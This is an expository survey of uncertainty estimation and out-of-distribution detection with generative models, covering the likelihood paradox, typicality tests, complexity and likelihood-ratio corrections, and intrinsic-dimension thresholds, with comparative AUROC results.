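# Uncertainty estimation for detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to generative models

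## Generative models, unfamiliar inputs and kinds of uncertainty

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and can then produce new examples that resemble them. Uncertainty estimation produces a number that indicates how far to trust a model's result for a given input. The number is most useful when the input comes from a source the training data did not cover, or was designed to make the model fail. Ordinary image classifiers give poor warning in both cases. In *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Glazunov (2025) gave a picture of a measuring tape to a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, none of which is "measuring tape". The classifier labelled it a chainsaw with a probability of at least 90%. A deliberately altered photograph of a cat was labelled a peacock,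 also with a probability of at least 90%.

A classifier models p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x, which does not measure how typical x is. A generative model learns p(x), the distribution of the inputs, so researchers have tried using such models to provide a warning signal for unusual inputs. Some methods take this signal directly from the generative model. Others use its latent space, the compact set of coordinates in which it represents inputs, to map where a separate classifier is uncertain.

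### What a generative model does with an input

The likelihood of an input is the probability density p(x) that the model assigns to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that one has to integrate a density over a region to get a probability. Papers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the input, so fewer bits per dimension mean a higher density. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if two such images differ by one bit per dimension, their densities differ by a factor of 2³⁰⁷².

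Training by maximum likelihood raises the density a model assigns to the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, from the data's distribution to the model's. That divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data can occur, so the model has to cover the data. But the objective never evaluates any other input, and only the requirement that the total probability equal one limits the density elsewhere. This constraint is too weak to ensure that unfamiliar inputs receive low density, and Nalisnick and colleagues found unfamiliar images with higher likelihoods than the training data.

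A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x into a small cloud of latent points, q(z|x), and the decoder turns a latent point z back into an input. To generate something new, one draws z from a simple fixed distribution, the prior p(z), and decodes it. The exact likelihood would take an integral over all latent points, which is out of reach for a realistic decoder, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

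$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Good reconstruction raises the bound, and encodings far from the prior lower it. Lai and colleagues show that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is exactly the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of latent points that could have produced x. Training keeps this mismatch small on the training data, but the bound may be much looser for inputs from a different distribution.

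A normalizing flow passes the input through a chain of invertible layers f to a point z = f(x) with as many coordinates as x. Its likelihood is exact:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Running the layers backwards from a random z generates a new example.

An autoregressive model predicts each piece of the input, such as a pixel or a word, from the pieces before it. The likelihood is the product of these predictions, p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), and is again exact. PixelCNN, an image model, works this way, and so do most large language models. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that exact likelihoods constrain the structure of both families. A flow needs invertible layers whose Jacobian determinants are practical to compute, and an autoregressive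 model needs a fixed order for the pieces.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an example x₀ with Gaussian noise ε in a known proportion,

$$x_i = \bar\alpha_i x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i^2}\;\epsilon$$

and adjusts a network until it predicts ε well from the mixture and the noise level i. Generation starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. The usual training objective comes from a bound on the likelihood, as with a VAE. An existing image can also go in, though, at any noise level one likes, and the errors and sensitivities of the denoiser at each level are further things to measure. (Generative adversarial networks, the other well-known family, define no density at all, so they have no likelihood to read.)

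The input to a generative model may be a finished image to encode or score, or a condition, such as a text prompt or a starting picture, from which the model generates something else. A conditional image generator models p(x|c), the density of an output x given a condition c. It assigns no likelihood to c, so p(x|c) does not measure how unusual a prompt is. In a language model, the prompt is the beginning of the sequence that the model continues, so the product of the model's predictions gives the prompt a likelihood too.

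### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, while an in-distribution input could have come from the same source. The term "OOD" does not imply any intent to deceive. Experimenters usually test OOD detection by training on one dataset and using another as the unfamiliar source, but their definitions of OOD vary. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes both semantic shift, in which new classes appear, and covariate shift, in which the style or attributes of known classes change. *COOkeD* (2025), on detection for image classifiers, counts only new classes as OOD, on the grounds that a classifier should cope with a familiar object in new lighting. The wider definition is the natural one for generative models, since they may have no classes.

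Glazunov recounts a theorem by Fang and colleagues on the limits of classifiers that must also flag OOD inputs. Suppose that some region of input space has positive probability under both the familiar and the unfamiliar source, and that the available classifiers include one with no errors on familiar inputs and one with no errors on unfamiliar inputs. Then no learning algorithm that trains only on familiar data is guaranteed to approach the best detector in every such case, however much data it has. A detector can still separate one particular pair of sources well, which is what experiments measure. Glazunov takes the theorem as a reason to move from classifiers to generative models. That seems reasonable, though a density model would also fail on an input that could have come from either source.

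An adversarial input is one that somebody has made on purpose to cause a wrong output, usually by a small change to an ordinary input. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that there is no precise definition. The commonest one requires an input close to a real example, by some measure of pixel distance, that the network classifies wrongly with a high score. One of the simplest recipes, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss ℓ:

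$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell)$$

Another kind of input is the meaningless image, which looks like nothing in the training data but which a classifier still assigns to some class with high confidence. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) includes these images in its definition of an adversarial example. In the companion paper, Smith and Gal treat them as a related type, since people often make them to visualise what a network responds to rather than to attack it. Such an image is always OOD, and it is also adversarial if its maker wanted the wrong label. It is a clean test of an uncertainty estimate because it lies far from all the training data by any reasonable measure, so the model should not make a confident prediction.

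### Ambiguity, ignorance and how to tell them apart

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. A scrawled digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not settle which it is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of relevant data, and more data would reduce it. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs aim to measure epistemic uncertainty, because an ambiguous digit can still be typical of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the distinction is a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a digit that is ambiguous at low resolution may be clear at a higher one.

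The standard way to separate the two is to take many plausible networks, all of which fit the training data, and compare their predictions on the same input. Let p₁, …, p_N be the class probabilities from N sampled networks and p̄ their average. Predictive entropy is the spread of the average,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

and it is high whenever the averaged prediction is undecided, for whatever reason. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks:

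$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)$$

The remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions made with different plausible weights. Smith and Gal explain that this quantity is called mutual information because it is the information one would expect to gain about the network's weights by learning the input's true label.

| Predictions of the sampled networks | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
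|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 90/10, half 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half give 100/0, half 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All give 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Predictive entropy cannot distinguish the top three rows. Mutual information can, and it ranks them by how far the networks differ.

Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the average entropy is never negative. If an attacker pushes the averaged prediction to 99/1, predictive entropy falls to 0.08 bits, so mutual information can be at most 0.08 bits, however the individual networks behave.

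*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects several objections to mutual information, including that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. With two classes, if the sampled networks' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is about as close to complete ignorance as a collection can get, mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It is 1 bit when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. The paper's alternative is the variance of each class's probability across networks. For the second row of the table, this splits a total of 0.25 into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Smith and Gal show that the variance is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information.

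Using only a few networks also limits how much uncertainty can be classed as epistemic. If four of five networks are fully certain of one class in a two-class problem and the fifth gives it 90%, predictive entropy is 0.14 bits, average entropy is 0.09 and mutual information, which measures disagreement, is 0.05. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that, for two classes, sets with at most one network short of full certainty show the most disagreement possible at their level of predictive entropy. So when five networks have a predictive entropy of 0.14 bits, at most about a third of it can be attributed to epistemic uncertainty, whatever the input. For N networks, the constraint applies only where average entropy is at most 1/N bits, and it shrinks as networks are added.

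Larger networks tend to be more confident, which pushes their predictions into this corner. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers of about 4 million to 41 million parameters on small photographs and handwritten digits, holding out three classes as the OOD set. In the largest, mutual information fell to roughly 20% of predictive entropy. Detection of the held-out classes still improved with size, so mutual information remained useful for ranking inputs, but a low absolute value from a large network is weak evidence that an input is familiar. Average entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, often detected the held-out classes better than mutual information did.

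### Where the sampled networks come from

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over settings of its weights rather than a single setting. The distribution is called the prior before training and the posterior after the data have ruled out most settings. To make a prediction, one draws networks from the posterior and averages their predictions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so the result depends on how well it is approximated.

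Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful of the common methods for approximating the posterior over a model's weights. It treats a setting of the weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the weights suit both the data and the prior. It gives the ball a random push, follows it as it rolls, records where it ends up, and repeats. Gal and Smith call HMC the gold standard but note that it scales badly to large datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from HMC reference runs.

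Monte Carlo dropout requires the least computation of these methods. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version also does this at test time, repeating the prediction, say 20 times, with a different random subset of units each time. It needs only one trained network and no special training. However, the subsets all stay close to a single solution, so their predictions are too similar, particularly far from the training data, where differences between them would be most useful. The dropout rate also directly sets the size of the uncertainty.

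Deep ensembles consist of several networks, commonly five, trained from different random starting weights without Bayesian methods. The networks reach different solutions that fit the data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg judge the resulting uncertainty estimates the best in general use, but caution that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Five networks also take five times as much computation as one. All these methods also apply to generative models, where one can sample or train several VAEs and compare the likelihoods they assign to an image.

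### Scores, thresholds and attackers who know the detector

A detection score is a number computed from an input, such as mutual information or bits per dimension, that should be higher for bad inputs than for good ones. The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad inputs but raises more false alarms, so the best threshold depends on the application.

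To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold, and take the area under the curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a random bad input scores above a random good one. If three bad inputs score 3, 5 and 8 and three good ones score 1, 2 and 4, the bad input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 (some papers, such as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), write these as 100 and 50). An AUROC below 0.5 means that bad inputs tend to score lower than good ones.

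A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because AUROC does not account for how rare bad inputs are. If one input in a thousand is bad and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, there are about 50 false alarms for every bad input caught. For similar reasons, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%.

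The discussion so far assumes that the bad inputs are fixed. An AUROC on a set of unfamiliar images is an average over images chosen without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of both the detector and the model it protects. The attacker searches for an altered input x′ that gets the wrong label and keeps the detection score under the threshold, for instance by adding the score to the quantity being minimised. If the detector is random, as with dropout, the attacker can average over many draws. One success may be enough for the attacker, so average performance on a test set is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. Even a detector that withstands every attack tried so far may fail against a different one.

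Smith and Gal cite a 2017 survey by Carlini and Wagner in which every defence examined against adversarial inputs failed, except for one based on dropout uncertainty, which partly worked. But attackers can also target the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Smith propose a gradient-free attack on dropout networks that searches for "holes", places far from the training data where the estimated epistemic uncertainty is wrongly low.

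## Why likelihood misleads, and scores that correct it

The simplest detector built from a density model rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. The reasoning is that a classifier has probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to make reliable decisions there. For images and audio, the obstacle seemed to be training a good enough density model, as Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) recall in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. By 2018 the models were good enough to test the method, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that it failed.

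Glow, a normalizing flow, gave higher density to unfamiliar images than to test images from the dataset it was trained on. When trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, it averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10's test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Fewer bits mean higher density, so a density threshold would reject the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST's grey images of clothing averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.833 on MNIST's handwritten digits.

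The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. The inversion also appeared in PixelCNN and in VAEs, and it lasted throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. Plain images of a single colour received the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The likelihood paradox is that this model assigns high density to house numbers, yet sampling from it never produces anything like one, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*.

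The inversion persists in newer models. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, trained a more recent kind of flow on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.026 against SVHN, which is almost perfectly inverted. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still call likelihoods unreliable for continuous flows, which carry an input to noise along a learned velocity field. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can also fail catastrophically. But the inversion depends on the set-up. Kim and Yoon's flow separated clothing from digits fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88. They had enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels, and either this or the different flow may explain the result.

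### Variance and curvature

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent density term and a volume term. When Nalisnick and colleagues measured the two terms separately, the latent density of house numbers was slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term was high enough to give house numbers the higher total likelihood. They then built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every input, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

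This constant-volume version is simple enough to analyse. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one, and suppose that both have the same mean x₀. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around x₀ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

where Σ is the covariance of each dataset. In a constant-volume flow with a Gaussian prior, the log-density curves downwards from its peak. Data that spread less around the mean therefore get a higher average. Filling in the measured variances of the three colour channels turns the right-hand side into

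$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

Here σ_ψ² is the variance of the prior and the α's depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's. Since squares cannot be negative, the sign is the same whatever the weights are, so further training would not reverse it. The formula also explains the asymmetry, because only the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. As a check, the researchers moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces variance, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

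The derivation assumes equal means and a roughly Gaussian density with one peak. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) challenges the single-peak assumption. Clothing falls into clusters such as trousers and shoes, and a smooth invertible map from a one-peaked prior to separate clusters must leave some density between them. In a two-dimensional toy problem with two clusters, a flow with a one-peaked prior gave unfamiliar points an average log-likelihood of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of the real data. A two-peaked prior lowered the average for unfamiliar points to −40.11.

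The remedy was less complete on real images. When the researchers trained Glow only on trousers and sneakers, a two-peaked prior raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But digits also kept a high likelihood when the model had a one-peaked prior and was trained only on trousers, so clusters cannot be the whole cause. The method also has practical limits, because someone must assign each training image to a peak beforehand and a full dataset would need very many peaks.

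### The typical set

A point can have high density even if samples almost never fall near it. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre, almost all of them between 53 and 58. The log-density there is lower than at the centre by about 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, per dimension, so the centre has about 2²²¹⁶ times the density of a typical sample. But practically no sample lands near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

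The typical set is the region where samples do fall: the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing for membership of this set, which means treating an unusually high likelihood as suspicious too. The test flags a batch of M inputs when

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

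where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. The tolerance ε comes from drawing many batches of size M from familiar images held out of training and measuring how far their averages stray. No unfamiliar data are necessary, and any model with a computable likelihood will do.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test caught 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. Larger batches do better because averaging cancels much of the variation between individual images. This only helps if all the images in a batch come from the same source, so a filter that receives mixed inputs one at a time has to test each one alone (M = 1).

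In that single-image setting, Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers with a two-sided test of this kind. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it was 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. (Their comparison with earlier work lists typicality at 0.42, next to other methods' AUROCs. That number is the share of two-image batches caught at one threshold, so it makes the test look worse than it is.)

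The test also fails in some cases where larger batches do not help. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR-10 photographs looked slightly more typical than the faces. A PixelCNN trained on clothing could not separate clothing images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, even in batches of 25. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) explain in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that the test uses the entropy of the training data but has no corresponding term for the incoming data, so very different images can pass if their likelihoods happen to match.

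The Gaussian picture does not directly apply to Glow's latent space either. If encoded training images are distributed roughly as the prior requires, moving to the centre of latent space can raise the likelihood by at most 0.72 bits per dimension. House numbers gained 1.07, and the separate measurements of Glow's two terms show the gain in the volume term. Consistent with this, a test that uses only distance in latent space caught only 19% of batches of ten house numbers, while the full typicality test caught all of them.

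A latent point can also have the right length without resembling a random sample. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 is at distance √3072 from the origin, so its density is typical. Bomatter and colleagues therefore test the individual coordinates. They map an image to noise with a continuous flow and treat the resulting 3,072 values as a sample. One statistic measures how far the values depart from a bell curve, and another uses their power spectrum to look for correlations. The score is the more extreme of the two, relative to familiar images. It works on one image at a time, needs no unfamiliar data, and consistently beat likelihood and typicality in their comparisons between datasets.

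### Simple images, backgrounds and entropy

Serrà and colleagues computed likelihoods for a dozen datasets under a single Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and the order looked like a ranking by visual simplicity. Plain colours had the highest likelihood, followed by drawings and digits on black, and random noise had the lowest. To isolate the effect, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step.

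They then measured complexity by the length of the compressed image file. With PNG compression, this length had a correlation of −0.94 with Glow's log-likelihood. Compressed length alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.077, compared with 0.083 for Glow's likelihood, so for this purpose the computationally intensive generative model did little more than a file-size check.

There is a short derivation behind this. For data from any source Q, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem write the average log-likelihood as

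$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - H(Q)$$

The KL term measures how badly the model fits Q, which is what a detector needs. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied Q is and does not depend on the model. If house numbers have much lower entropy than CIFAR-10 photographs, they can score higher despite a far worse fit. Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to the house numbers only, which raises their entropy. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, roughly two and a half of the 256 brightness levels, the AUROC rose from near 0 to near 1. Doing this in practice would require already knowing which images are unfamiliar.

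A more practical correction is to subtract the complexity. The input-complexity score of Serrà and colleagues is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

with both terms in bits per dimension and L(x) the length of the losslessly compressed input. A high score means that the general-purpose compressor describes the input more efficiently than the trained model does. Since a compressor that uses L bits implicitly assigns a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the score is a likelihood ratio between a universal model and the specialised one. It needs no second network and no tuning, only a suitable compressor.

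With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and for faces from 0.621 to 0.863. It did less well on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other classes, with an AUROC of 0.736 under Glow and 0.535 under PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. Even the 0.736 overstates how well the score detects unfamiliar classes. These AUROCs compare unfamiliar images with the training images, and CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 in the same comparison, so the score partly detects whether an image was in the training set.

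The result can depend heavily on the compressor. When a model trained on clothing images was used to detect digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Bomatter and colleagues point out that some kinds of data have no good compressor.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) had arrived at a ratio differently in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, while trying to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never encountered. Their model's likelihood followed GC-content, the proportion of Gs and Cs in a sequence, which is a crude statistic that many unrelated bacteria share. In clothing images, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of black pixels, which is high in MNIST digits because of their black background.

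Their remedy is to train a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which a random 10 to 20% of the letters or pixels have been replaced. The corruption destroys specific patterns but keeps the general statistics. The score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x)$$

where p_θ is the ordinary model and p_θ₀ the background model. Where both predict a background pixel equally well, its contribution cancels. What remains comes from the pixels that the ordinary model predicts better, and a low total suggests an unfamiliar input.

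The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The DNA problem was harder because the new bacteria were relatives of the known ones. The AUROC there rose from 0.626 to 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate was still 47%, which is high for a medical test.

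Using the ratio requires training a second model and choosing how much to corrupt the training data. Ren and colleagues chose the amount using other unfamiliar data, such as NotMNIST letters for the clothing model, though they also show that simulated data can work.

Taking averages shows what the ratio does and where it can go wrong. Both log-likelihoods contain the same −H(Q), so it cancels, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem are left with

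$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\mathrm{LLR}(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The score is correctly low when unfamiliar data fit the background model about as well as the ordinary one, or better. If they fit the background model much worse, the score is high and the detector fails to flag them. Whether that happens depends on the unfamiliar data, which are not available during training.

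### High density in a thin region

A model can put high density on house numbers and never generate one, and none of this quite explains how. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to volume. Probability is density times volume, so a region can have very high density and still hold almost no probability if it is thin enough.

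Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians far apart. The familiar one has weight 1 − δ and spreads by σ in two directions and by a tiny ε in the third, like a sheet of paper. The unfamiliar one has weight δ and spreads by σ in one direction and by ε in the other two, like a thread. At their centres, the ratio of the densities is

$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

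With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the thread has about ten times the density of the sheet. But only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, because its volume is smaller by a factor of σ/ε = 10,000.

Training would do little to remove such a thread. If all the training data lie on the sheet, the thread multiplies the density the model gives them by 0.999, which lowers their log-likelihood by only 0.0014 bits per example. Researchers dispute whether the models simply fit badly. Zhang and colleagues, whose argument Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss, blame the failures on errors of fit. A perfect model would give zero density to images that can never occur in the training distribution, so if photographs of animals and of house numbers do not overlap, some such error must be involved. In the example, the error is real but far too small to show up in the training objective. Kamkari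 and colleagues also found that a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images lower likelihoods than it gave digits, which a mismatch between the model and the training data cannot explain.

Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work that helps explain why the thin regions of high density include images of house numbers in particular. It showed that convolutional flows respond mainly to fine local texture and to correlations between neighbouring pixels. Nearly all photographs have these features, so a flow also assigns high density to other images that share them.

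The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a point is the number of directions in which the density extends around it, which is two for the sheet and one for the thread. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID by taking the Jacobian of the map from latent space to images and counting its singular values above a cut-off. This count is the number of directions in which moving the latent point noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and record the direction in which the model would move each one. These directions point back towards the surface on which the data lie, so subtracting the number of independent ones from the total number of dimensions gives the LID. In both cases, they choose the cut-off so that the LID estimates on training images match those from a standard nearest-neighbour method.

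The detector uses two thresholds:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \log p(x) < \psi_L \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{LID}(x) < \psi_{\mathrm{LID}}$$

An input passes only if it has high density and the density around it extends in enough directions for the region to contain non-negligible probability. This test requires one trained model and no out-of-distribution examples, but it takes a lot of computation. The diffusion version needs more noisy copies of an image than the image has values, which is more than 3,072 for a small colour image. The flow version needs the full Jacobian, which Bomatter and colleagues consider prohibitive for modern flow-matching models.

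The dual threshold reached an AUROC of 0.936 on house numbers and 0.655 on faces with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.944 and 0.648 with a diffusion model. A normalized autoencoder, built for detection with some loss of image quality, reached 0.887 on faces. The dual threshold's AUROCs are also somewhat inflated, because Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires the unfamiliar data. When a score has only one threshold, the false-alarm rate determines it.

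### The corrections side by side

Researchers mostly test corrections on pairs of datasets where likelihood fails. Two groups also tested them on the reverse pairs, where likelihood works. The table gives AUROCs, with the training dataset before the arrow and the unfamiliar one after it.

| Score | Measured by | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | FashionMNIST → MNIST | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | MNIST → FashionMNIST |
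|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Complexity | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Likelihood ratio | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 | 0.944 |
| Dual threshold | Kamkari and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Likelihood | Kim and Yoon | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
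| Complexity | Kim and Yoon | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | Kim and Yoon | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | Kim and Yoon | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The ratio and complexity scores each make at least one easy case much worse. A ratio that detects 97% of digit–clothing pairs correctly in one direction detects only 9% in the other. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned these methods to the well-known failures. The two groups also report very different AUROCs for the likelihood ratio on house numbers, 0.299 in one study and 0.851 in the other, and Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931 with an autoregressive model. A published AUROC for one of these corrections therefore applies to a particular model, background and set of images, and is a poor guide to results on others. The dual threshold is the only correction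 in the table that never falls below plain likelihood, but only one of the two groups tested it.

Telling faces from CIFAR-10 images remains difficult for every score here. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that likelihood corrections in general fall short because they reduce everything the model has computed to one or a few numbers. Other corrections compare likelihoods from several models, as the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion does, or use a diffusion model's denoising errors.

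Outside knowledge can raise AUROCs considerably, but then it is unclear what the generative model contributes. Kim and Yoon use an image classifier trained on ImageNet to measure how similar an input is to the training images. They add more noise to less similar inputs, then compute the flow's likelihood. This gives AUROCs of 0.992 on house numbers and 0.983 on faces, but the similarity measure alone gives 0.995 and 0.989. Feeding the flow only the noise, without the image, works just as well.

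To test whether the flow added anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the similarities with random numbers that had an AUROC of only about 0.75. The combined score reached about 0.8 on three pairs with SVHN as the training set. But the flow's plain likelihood has an AUROC above 0.99 on those three pairs, so adding the noise removed most of the flow's ability to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### Limits of principle

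Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed that even with a perfect density model, low density would not be a reliable sign of an outlier, because density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem summarise this argument.

Suppose a measurement u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range. Recording √u instead changes the density at the point corresponding to u to 2√u, and recording u² changes it to 1/(2u).

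| Value of u | Density of u | Density of √u | Density of u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 0.81 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.62 |

All three columns describe the same data exactly. A threshold at 1 rejects the small value with √u and the large value with u². An image file involves similar arbitrary choices, such as how to encode brightness.

Density therefore cannot define strangeness independently of the representation, though it may still work well in a sensibly chosen one. Likelihood ratios between two densities avoid this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The argument also cannot fully explain the paradox. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues trained assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change their probabilities, yet it too assigned higher probabilities to house numbers.

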